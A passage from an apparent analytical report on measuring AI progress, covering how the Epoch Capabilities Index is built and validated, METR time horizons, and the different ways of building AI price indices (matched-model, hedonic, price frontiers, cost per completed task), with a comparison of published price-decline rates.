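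The ratio splice from the previous section would fail here. B's scores give a linking factor of $88/12 = 7.3$, which would turn C's 50% on the new test into 367% on the old one.

A real dataset contains many such links, though most pairs of model and benchmark have no score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The method can tolerate these gaps as long as enough models have scores on both old and new benchmarks. Links are weakest for the newest benchmarks, on which few models do well yet. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are, because nearly all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

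### From raw scores to an ECI value

Epoch AI first puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1. It adjusts multiple-choice scores for guessing. On a test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a score of 70% becomes $(0.70 - 0.25)/0.75 = 60\%$. It also adjusts for faulty questions, which lower the highest achievable score. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its first three tiers, so a raw score of 27% becomes $0.27/0.57 = 47\%$. Epoch AI excludes benchmarks that produce Elo ratings because those ratings have no maximum.

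A model gets an ECI value only if at least four of its rescaled scores fall between 10% and 90%. The earlier rule required only four scores of any size. The stricter rule makes sense given the error formula above, because four scores of 99% would provide very little information about a model's capability. If a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

The builder then fits the model by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying every slope by some factor and dividing every capability and difficulty by it. So the builder has to choose a zero point and a unit. Epoch AI does this by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

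Ho and colleagues used least squares, which picks the single set of values with the smallest squared errors, plus a small penalty on large values. In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every quantity. It starts from deliberately vague assumptions, with flat distributions for capability and difficulty, and treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution, a curve confined to values between 0 and 1:

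$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\kappa_b,\ (1-\mu)\kappa_b\big), \qquad \kappa_b = \frac{1 - 4\sigma_b^2}{4\sigma_b^2}.$$

This gives exactly the noise described above. A sampling program then draws several thousand complete sets of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, drawing more plausible sets more often. Epoch AI maps every draw onto the ECI scale and publishes each model's mean, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

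Álvarez and Barry say the new statistical model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets them compare AI models directly. Two AI models' intervals can overlap even when one is almost certainly better, because both scores depend on the same uncertain benchmark difficulties and so move up or down together. Counting how often one scores above the other across the draws avoids this problem.

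The uncertainty is large at the frontier. In data from 1 September 2026, before the revision, Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Each interval covers nearly half a year of progress. Epoch AI fixes the values of the two anchor models, so they have no interval, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. The interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which is close to the GPT-5 anchor, and 9.3 points wide for the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

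Each refit can also change the scores of models already in the index. In an early version of the data, which covered 147 models, Epoch AI scored Kimi K2 at 134.9. By September 2026 its score was 140.6, with an interval of 137.4 to 142.4 that excluded the old value. Many models moved by less than a point, and new benchmark scores for Kimi K2 may explain its larger change. Anyone who uses the ECI as a component should save each version of the data, because apparent growth between two dates may partly come from revisions.

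### How Ho and colleagues tested the method

Ho and colleagues first checked that the ranking matched what the models' users would expect, such as GPT-5 placing above OpenAI's earlier o3, but almost any reasonable average would pass that test.

A more demanding check used time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models with a published horizon and fitted a straight line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from estimated capability. When they tested the line on the remaining models, it accounted for 85% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.85$).

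Both quantities rise steadily over time, which makes a high $R^2$ easier to get. The comparison with single benchmarks is more informative, since their scores also rise over time. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an $R^2$ of 0.75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had a higher $R^2$ than the combined scale, at 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR horizon. METR's horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, so repeating this check on the current index would be partly circular.

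The scores predicted from each model's estimated capability matched its actual scores with an average $R^2$ of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The capability estimates were fitted to these same scores, so the result shows that one number per model describes existing data fairly well. It is weaker evidence that the number would predict scores on a new benchmark.

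The prediction errors differed by company. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

### Anchors

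Ho and colleagues anchored their scale to WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, by fixing its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. A benchmark anchor keeps its meaning as models are added and dropped, but it is only as reliable as the scores on that one test. Old tests may have leaked into training data, which can also distort a price index (see "Building a price index that allows for better models").

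Epoch AI's model anchors are easier for users to relate to, since many people have used both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The drawback is that the gap between the two models defines the unit. If new benchmark results made GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet look 10% larger, GPT-5 would stay at 150 and each point would represent a larger capability difference. The reported frontier trend would then fall from 14 points a year to 12.7, even with no new evidence about recent models.

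Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 (high) scores 2.65 on the scale that Ho and colleagues used. The two models are 20 ECI points apart, so one ECI point is about 0.042 units on that scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability grew 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year.

### One dimension or several

A single number is a simplification, and its limits are clearest when people take the same tests as the models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but score near chance on GPQA's science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both.

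In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four skills in place of one. The term inside the S-curve becomes a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{b,k}\, C_{m,k} - D_b,$$

where $C_{m,k}$ is the model's level on skill $k$ and $a_{b,k}$ is how much benchmark $b$ draws on that skill. The researchers named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). On scientific knowledge, frontier models probably came out above every human group, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, human experts still led.

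The four-skill model predicted held-out scores far better than the one-dimensional version, good evidence that benchmark scores reflect more than one ability. But the data were barely enough to support it. Scores filled only 6% of the grid, and repeated runs produced different sets of skills. The runs agreed on the skills only after the researchers assumed that expert groups are at least as good as less skilled people at everything and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on agentic capabilities. Another problem is that nobody had run the tests that most clearly define the legacy skill on models released after mid-2024.

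Epoch AI publishes a general index and separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics as you would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. This is probably the most practical arrangement for an index builder who wants one headline number, since the general index can track the overall trend while the field indices show when progress differs between fields.

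### Best score or a fixed setting

Most current models have several effort settings, and the choice between them can matter as much as a new release. In Epoch AI's early data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 with a large reasoning budget and 138.1 without one, a difference equal to almost four months of frontier progress.

Epoch AI now takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, which suits an index of what the best models can do. But the best setting for one benchmark may not be the best for another, so the ECI can describe a combination of settings that no user can select at once. Taking the maximum also makes noise look like progress. If a model has five equally good settings, the highest of the five scores will on average exceed a single score by about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise, so the index will drift upwards if developers keep adding settings.

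A fixed setting would avoid both effects, but companies define their settings differently, so one developer's "medium" may not match another's. An index builder who wants to measure capability at a fixed budget needs cost data. "What happens to the AI trend without inference cost or compute" covers this.

### Missing and developer-reported scores

The fit ignores empty cells in the grid. This is harmless if the gaps are unrelated to how well the model would have done, but developers choose which results to publish and may leave out the bad ones.

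If a developer runs a model on eight tests and publishes the best four, those four scores will be too high by an average of about 0.73 standard deviations. If each test measures capability with an error of 1.9 points, as ARC-AGI did in the example above, the model's estimated capability will be about 1.4 points too high. With tests as shallow as WeirdML, it will be 3.6 points too high.

Fourteen of the ECI's 59 benchmarks rely on developer-reported scores, and most of these are older tests that Epoch AI added to extend its range of difficulty. Epoch AI runs 13 of the others itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable to the developer. That limits cherry-picking, but it doesn't stop developers from training for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index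 may understate how far those models trail closed ones.

### What one ECI point means

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Under the formula, the scale is linear in the sense that each point multiplies a model's odds on benchmark $b$, $\mu/(1-\mu)$, by $e^{\alpha_b}$, whatever the starting level. Ten points multiply the odds by 8.2 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML.

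The steps are equal in this sense because of the curve chosen. Replacing $C$ in the formula with $14 \log_2 C'$, where $C' = 2^{C/14}$ is a new scale, leaves every prediction unchanged, so benchmark scores can't be used to determine which scale is right. But a frontier that gains 14 points a year on the first scale doubles every year on the second, so whether progress is linear depends partly on the scale. A sudden change in pace would show up on both scales, but gradual acceleration could appear on only one, which complicates the tests in "Checking an index before relying on it".

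An ECI value also does not directly measure what a model can do at work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

### Time horizons as a unit

METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has a more concrete unit, the time people take to complete a task. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The ECI's method is similar, except that Epoch AI infers a task's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures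 it by how long people take.

GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and the model itself usually works several times faster. Those people have little background on the task, so a 2-hour horizon is closer to 2 hours of work by a new contractor than by an experienced employee.

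The unit becomes unreliable for long tasks, where it would be most useful. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people 8 hours or more. None takes more than 30 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Estimates below 16 hours are also imprecise. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's recent rate. The ECI's 90% interval for the same model covered less than 3 months of frontier progress, although it assumes that one number describes a model well enough.

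The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable fits lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Failures on very easy tasks strongly affect the standard curve and flatten it. METR still considers task selection a larger source of error than the analysis. *WeirdML Time Horizons* supports this. It estimates time horizons on WeirdML and gets 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about three and six times METR's figures. Growth rates agree better, with the WeirdML horizon doubling every 4.8 months and METR's every 4.3 since 2023. But METR's earlier version, with fewer tasks, gave 5.4 months for the same period.

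When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate, though the two trends cover different periods. An index builder can use this conversion to combine ECI points with log prices, since 14 points become 2.8 doublings, or 1.94 in natural logs. The result is easier to interpret than an arbitrary weight, but it is still a choice of weight, because a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as valuable.

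The conversion also shows how far the frontier has moved past METR's tasks. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 is 11 points above Claude Opus 4.6's, which would put Astra's time horizon at around 55 hours. METR's suite can't be used to check this estimate because its longest task takes 30 hours.

### Why the ECI leaves out cost and compute

Epoch AI fits the ECI to benchmark scores alone, without data on prices, release dates, training time or compute. Ho and colleagues contrast this method with earlier combined measures that assume some relationship between performance and training compute or task length. They wanted to make as few assumptions as possible so that the scale could capture whatever the benchmarks measure. This also meant that the fit did not force the steady rise they found in frontier capability.

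Leaving compute out of the index also lets researchers compare capability with compute afterwards. Epoch AI combined its capability scores with data on training compute and estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If the scores had included compute, that estimate would have partly reflected the weight Epoch AI gave to compute.

Spending still affects the ECI indirectly, through the most expensive version of each model. Five of the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026 were OpenAI's "pro" versions, which use more compute per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, and the ordinary GPT-5.5, released the same day, scored 158.7. The extra 3 points equal about 11 weeks of frontier progress.

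## Building a price index that allows for better models

Suppose model A costs $10 per million tokens, and a developer releases model B at the same price with twice the capability on some chosen scale. No seller has changed a price, but a buyer who moves from A to B now pays $5 per unit of capability instead of $10. A price index could fall by half, stay flat or do something in between, depending on how its builder compares B with A. The choice matters a great deal for AI because most of the improvement arrives as new models. Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper run from 7% a year to more than 13-fold a year, and anyone who includes prices in a composite has to choose a way to make that comparison.

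### Matched-model indices and official statistics

A matched-model index compares each model's price only with the same model's price in the previous period. For every model on sale in two consecutive months, the builder divides the new price by the old one, then averages the ratios (usually with the Jevons formula) and chains the monthly results. A new model has no earlier price, so it stays out of the calculation in its first month and is compared only with itself after that. If no seller changes the price of an existing model, the index stays flat even when new models enter.

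This method can still work if competition is strong enough. If A's seller has to cut its price to $5 to keep its customers, the improvement enters the index through A's discount. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) call this an implicit quality adjustment in their Federal Reserve note *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*. It requires the discount on old versions to match the value of the new features. AI sellers mostly don't cut the prices of old models by nearly that much, which is why Zhu found a matched-model fall of only 0.07 a year in logs (7%). Similarly, once chip makers stopped cutting the posted prices of existing microprocessors, a matched-model producer price index understated how fast chips were getting cheaper.

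The US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices consumer software with matched models. It follows identical items from month to month, links in a substitute only when an item disappears, and makes no explicit adjustment for quality. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses this series in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the inflation measure that the Federal Reserve targets. The series had fallen 5.3% a year on average since 2000, but from November 2025 to March 2026 it rose at an annualised rate of 73%.

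Barbarino and colleagues suspect that measurement error explains part of this jump. The consumer price category includes flash drives, which had become about 70% more expensive as AI data centres bought up memory chips, while the PCE category contains no storage devices. Software companies have also added AI features to fixed-price subscriptions. If customers use those features heavily and the company raises its price to cover the computing bill, the official index counts the extra use as inflation.

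To see how much quality could matter, Barbarino and colleagues compared successive models in three families, such as GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.4, and found an average improvement of 39.4% across 117 benchmark comparisons. They assumed that a quarter of this gain reached consumers as better software, which makes software 9.9% better in four months, or 32.6% at an annual rate. Dividing the price rise by the quality gain gives $1.743/1.326 = 1.31$, so a 74% rise in software prices becomes a 31% rise. After they also removed the flash drives, the rise for the whole category fell from 73% to 22%. The category would have risen 1% if half the gain had reached consumers and, by the same arithmetic, fallen 25% if all of it had.

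The result therefore depends mostly on an assumed share. The 39.4% is also a rough measure of quality, since an average of percentage gains treats a rise from 5% to 10% on a test as a doubling of quality. Barbarino and colleagues consider the figure a likely upper bound. Officials may soon change part of the official method. Axios' *Measurement tweaks will make inflation data look better* (2026) listed the counting of portable memory devices, video games and other tech products among the issues under consideration.

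### Hedonic indices

A hedonic index replaces the assumed share with an estimate from market prices. The builder uses a regression to find out how much more sellers charge for better models, then removes that part from the price change. Zhu's version is

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}.$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the posted price of listing $e$ (one model on one provider's channel) in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{et}$ is the error term. The price gradient $\beta$ is the rise in log price associated with one more unit of capability. The month effect $\delta_t$ is the level of log prices in month $t$ at a given capability, so the change in $\delta_t$ is the change in log price at constant quality.

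The regression also splits every monthly change into two parts:

$$\delta_t - \delta_{t-1} = \underbrace{\big(\overline{\log p}_t - \overline{\log p}_{t-1}\big)}_{\text{price term}} - \underbrace{\beta\,\big(\bar\theta_t - \bar\theta_{t-1}\big)}_{\text{quality term}}.$$

The bars denote averages over the listings on sale in each month. The price term is the change in average log price, and the quality term is the change in average capability, valued at its market price.

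Suppose a market sells three models with capabilities of 0, 1 and 2 at $2.50, $5 and $10. Each unit of capability doubles the price, so $\beta = \ln 2 = 0.69$. The next month, three new models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 replace them at the same three prices. The price term is zero and average capability has risen by 1, so the index falls by 0.69 in logs, or half. A matched-model index would not capture this fall, because no model is on sale in both months.

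The regression needs this spread of models. If only A and B were on sale, both at $10, it would estimate $\beta$ as zero, meaning that extra capability adds nothing to the price, and it would show no fall in price.

Old listings can also make the index understate the fall in prices. If the first three models stay on sale at their old prices next to the new ones, average capability rises by only half a unit and the gradient flattens to 0.55. The index then falls by 0.28 in logs, or 24%, although any buyer who switches still pays half as much for the same capability. This happens because an unweighted hedonic index counts all the prices on offer equally, including those that few people should accept.

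### How fast prices fell at constant quality

Zhu applied this method to 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, most of them recovered from archived web pages. Each price combines input and output token prices in a 3:1 ratio. The capability estimates come from a form of item response theory fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. About 500 of the priced models have a capability estimate, and the hedonic results are based on those. Zhu fitted a separate regression to each 13-month window and kept only the last monthly change from each, because the price of capability was changing. In the simplest version, the gradient fell from 1.24 to 0.63 per standard deviation of capability.

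The hedonic index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs) from January 2025 to July 2026, seven times the matched-model rate. The 95% interval is 10% to 59% a year (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). Zhu stopped at July 2026 because the price source changed in August.

Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the capability scores, which are estimates with errors of their own. Zhu compared three ways to handle this:

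| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly fall in logs, all ten anchors | Yearly fall in logs, without six suspect anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (chosen in advance) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (-0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (-0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimates, treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

In the plausible values method, Zhu drew 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range that fits its benchmark scores, computed the index for each draw and combined the results. The draws don't use prices, so they pull the estimated gradient between price and capability towards zero. Regression calibration moves each uncertain capability estimate towards the average of the models that entered the market in the same month, with the least certain moving furthest. Zhu doesn't know which method is right for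 these data. The central estimates of the annual price decline run from 0.34 to 0.89 log points, or 29% to 59%.

All six rates are at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate, so matched models probably understate the fall in prices. Without the suspect anchors, though, the gap between the two kinds of index is no longer statistically significant.

The gradient also gives the exchange rate that a composite needs to add capability to price. With a gradient of 1.00 (the median when Zhu treated the best estimates as exact), a capability gain of 0.69 standard deviations is worth as much as halving the price. With a gradient of 0.42 (using plausible values and excluding the suspect anchors), the equivalent gain is 1.65 standard deviations. Market prices narrow the weight somewhat, but still leave more than a twofold range.

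Zhu's index does not weight prices by spending, and it uses list prices, so it misses any change in the discounts that large customers get. One check suggests that weighting would make the index fall faster. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many AI providers, the hedonic index for 2025 fell by 1.94 a year in logs with all listings weighted equally and by 3.07 with listings weighted by tokens used. The sample is too small to say how much weighting would change the main result.

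### Why the spacing of the capability scale matters

Zhu checked the ten anchor benchmarks for leaks by testing whether equally capable models from different release years scored differently on the same benchmark. They did on six of the nine benchmarks with enough data: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande (also the anchor for Ho and colleagues' scale) and ARC, a set of school science questions. A leak would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. Comparing models released before and after each benchmark came out would be a cleaner test, but Zhu could not run it for seven of the ten benchmarks because nearly every model in the data is newer than the benchmark.

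When Zhu refitted the scale without the six, the ranking of models barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.998), but the hedonic index slowed down in every version. To see how this can happen, take a market with a weak and a strong model, both of which a new version replaces at the same price:

| Model | Price | Capability, first scale | Capability, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weak model | $1 | 0 | 0 |
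| New weak model | $1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Old strong model | $10 | 1 | 2 |
| New strong model | $10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The four models rank in the same order on both scales, and each new version scores 0.5 higher than the old one. On the first scale, the $1 and $10 models are one unit of capability apart, so the gradient is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ and the index falls by $2.30 \times 0.5 = 1.15$ in logs, or 68%. On the second scale, they are two units apart, so the gradient is 1.15 and the index falls by 0.58 in logs, or 44%.

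The same thing happened in Zhu's data. With the best estimates treated as exact, removing the six anchors barely changed the average capability gain (1.48 standard deviations before, 1.55 after) but cut the median gradient from 1.00 to 0.48. The quality term fell from 0.96 to 0.46 a year.

Stretching some gaps on the scale more than others distorts the price index, and a rank correlation can't detect it. Doubling every number does no harm, because the gradient halves. Uneven stretching is a problem for anyone who plans to use the Epoch Capabilities Index in a hedonic regression, because benchmark scores alone can't determine the spacing of that scale either. A builder should at least refit the scale without its oldest anchors and publish both price indices.

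### Price frontiers

A price frontier is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a fixed level of performance. The builder picks a benchmark and a score, finds the models that reach that score each month, and records the lowest price. In the opening example, the frontier at A's level stays at $10, since B costs the same. It falls only when someone releases a model as good as A for less money. Developers often do this with small models that match last year's large ones.

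*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that follows the frontier on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The report measures cost per question, which depends on both the number of tokens a model uses and the price of each token. On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (2.56 in logs). The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond (adjusted for guessing) fell far faster, dropping 725-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to $0.0004.

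These rates depend heavily on which scores the builder follows. Costs fell 16 to 19-fold a year on the mathematics benchmarks and 7 to 10-fold on the games. The decline also slows over time, from 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) right after a model first reaches a score to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, notes that Epoch AI didn't test this. An index that keeps adding newly reached scores will therefore fall faster than one that keeps its original scores, even in the same market.

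Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a similar quantity with a regression:

$$\log(\text{cost of running the benchmark}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t.$$

The logit is the log of the odds corresponding to the score, and $\beta_2$ is the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. They calculated each cost by multiplying the number of tokens a model used on the benchmark by the lowest price per token any provider charged. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and software engineering. When they included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

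Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. This fits the Epoch AI result, since models reached the highest scores most recently.

They then tried to separate better technology from thinner profit margins. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They divided the price trend for open-weight models by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining fall, about threefold per year, to better algorithms. This separation is useful for an index of technical progress, which shouldn't rise just because sellers accept lower margins.

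The big advantage of a frontier over a hedonic index is that it depends only on whether a model reaches a score, not on how the capability scale is spaced. Leaked benchmarks are still a problem, possibly a bigger one than in a hedonic index, because one cheap model that saw the test questions in training can set the price for the whole market. Pplware reports that Epoch AI lists training for the test as a limitation. The measure also assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest suitable model. Real customers don't, so they save less than the measure implies.

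### Price per token and price per completed task

Buyers want finished work, and its price depends on how many tokens a model uses and how often it succeeds:

$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out}}}{s}.$$

Here $p$ is a price per token, $n$ is the number of tokens in one attempt, with the model's reasoning counted as output, and $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per completed task, while one that costs $0.15 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $0.17. The formula assumes that the buyer can spot failures for free, which is reasonable for a maths problem with a known answer but not for a legal brief.

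Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well list prices predict what buyers pay by running eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by as much as 28 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but it cost 22% more over all the tasks, which implies that it used roughly 5.5 times as many billable tokens. An index of prices per token would put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2 on the frontier, but the order should be reversed for these tasks.

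*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) also builds an index on the completed task. It tracks the lowest expected cost of a correct answer as new models come out and compares it with the cost of a human expert. Gundlach and colleagues cite it for yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

Zhu tried to build a hedonic index per completed task but could not establish whether the price had fallen. The method multiplies each model's list price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis measured these token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, and 66% of the observations use a count measured later. Three versions of the index, which start in different months and differ in how many months each regression covers, gave a rise of 0.31 a year in logs, a rise of 0.79 and a fall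 of 0.48. All three intervals include zero, and the first runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45.

This null result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold fall, because Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. It mostly shows that a per-task index needs token counts from every month. Nobody can measure a model's token use after its developer withdraws it, so anyone planning such an index should start recording token use now.

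Spending can also rise while the price of reaching a fixed score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. They also found that on some benchmarks much of the progress came with this extra spending.

### Usage-weighted average prices

Another way to build a price index is to divide what customers spend by the tokens they buy. Silicon Data, which sells market data on AI computing, builds its LLM Token Expenditure Index this way, and the Ramp figure for American businesses works similarly.

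When users switch between models, the average price weighted by tokens can rise or fall even if no seller changes a price. Suppose half of all tokens go to a $10 model and half to a $1 model, so the average price is $5.50. If users move to the cheaper model until it handles 80% of tokens, the average falls by 49% to $2.80. If instead the expensive model improves enough to be worth using for 80% of tokens, the average rises by 49% to $8.20. The second case looks more like progress than the first, even though the average price rises.

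A builder with data for each model can separate the two effects. With $s_k$ for model $k$'s share of tokens and $p_k$ for its price,

$$\bar p_1 - \bar p_0 = \sum_k \frac{s_{k,0}+s_{k,1}}{2}\,(p_{k,1}-p_{k,0}) + \sum_k \frac{p_{k,0}+p_{k,1}}{2}\,(s_{k,1}-s_{k,0}).$$

The first sum is the effect of price changes and the second is the effect of switching. A new model has no earlier price, so the builder has to set $p_{k,0} = p_{k,1}$, which puts the model's whole effect into the second sum. In a market where most of the change comes from new models, the first sum is close to a matched-model index and, like that index, misses most of the change.

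Usage-weighted averages are still useful, although they don't measure what a fixed capability costs. They use the prices and quantities that customers choose, which list prices can't show, and they are the right measure for forecasting AI companies' revenue per token.

### Why the published rates differ

André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, report that the OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI prices, which covers image and audio models as well as text, fell about 80% on average in two years. Zhu converts this to a fall of 0.88 a year in logs. According to the OECD's methods note, *AIKoD data*, the price of a text model is three quarters input price and one quarter output price, averaged over all providers, and its quality is a weighted average of four kinds of test. To adjust for hidden reasoning tokens, the note describes multiplying the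 output price by the ratio of visible output tokens to all output tokens. Taken literally, that would make reasoning models look cheaper than they are, so the OECD presumably uses the inverse.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) fitted trends to 62 hand-compiled list prices without adjusting for quality. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for the most expensive. These estimates are hard to interpret because Du defines the groups by price. A model whose price falls far enough belongs in a cheaper group, so the trend within each group leaves out some of the decline.

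At the other extreme, the price of performance at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* repeats these prices from Stanford's AI Index.

| Source | What the index follows | Period | Unit | Yearly fall in logs | Equivalent |
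|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each listing's own price | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Token | 0.07 | 7% |
| Du, cheap models | List prices under $0.50 | 2020 to 2026 | Token | 0.63 | 47% |
| Zhu, hedonic | All benchmarked models on sale | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Token | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.89) | 40% (29% to 59%) |
| André and colleagues | Text, image and audio models | Mar 2023 to Jan 2025 | Token, image or hour of audio | 0.88 | 59% |
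| Gundlach and colleagues | Models on the price-performance frontier | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | Benchmark run | 1.6 to 2.3 | 5 to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest model at each score | 2023 to 2026 | Question | 2.56 | 13-fold |
| PYMNTS | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Nov 2022 to Oct 2024 | Token | 2.95 | 19-fold |

These estimates can all be right. The main difference is between indices of the whole market, which fall by less than 1 a year in logs, and indices of the cheapest suitable model, which fall by 1.6 or more. A market-wide index includes many listings that are no longer good value, as in the example where such listings cut the measured fall from 50% to 24%.

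However, this can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also computed a frontier from the same price data. The lowest price per token fell by 0.46 a year in logs among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 0.84 among models above the 75th percentile. The second figure is uncertain, ranging from 0.22 to 1.45 depending on the capability draw, but even 1.45 is well below Epoch AI's 2.56.

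The periods probably account for some of the remaining gap. Zhu's rates cover January 2025 onwards and miss the price falls of 2023 and 2024, when companies were first competing to sell chatbots at the level of GPT-4. But Epoch AI's measurements also reach into 2026, and the o3 example falls entirely within Zhu's window, give or take a month. (The longest version of the Epoch AI trend, back to 2021, relies on extrapolation and outside research, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out.)

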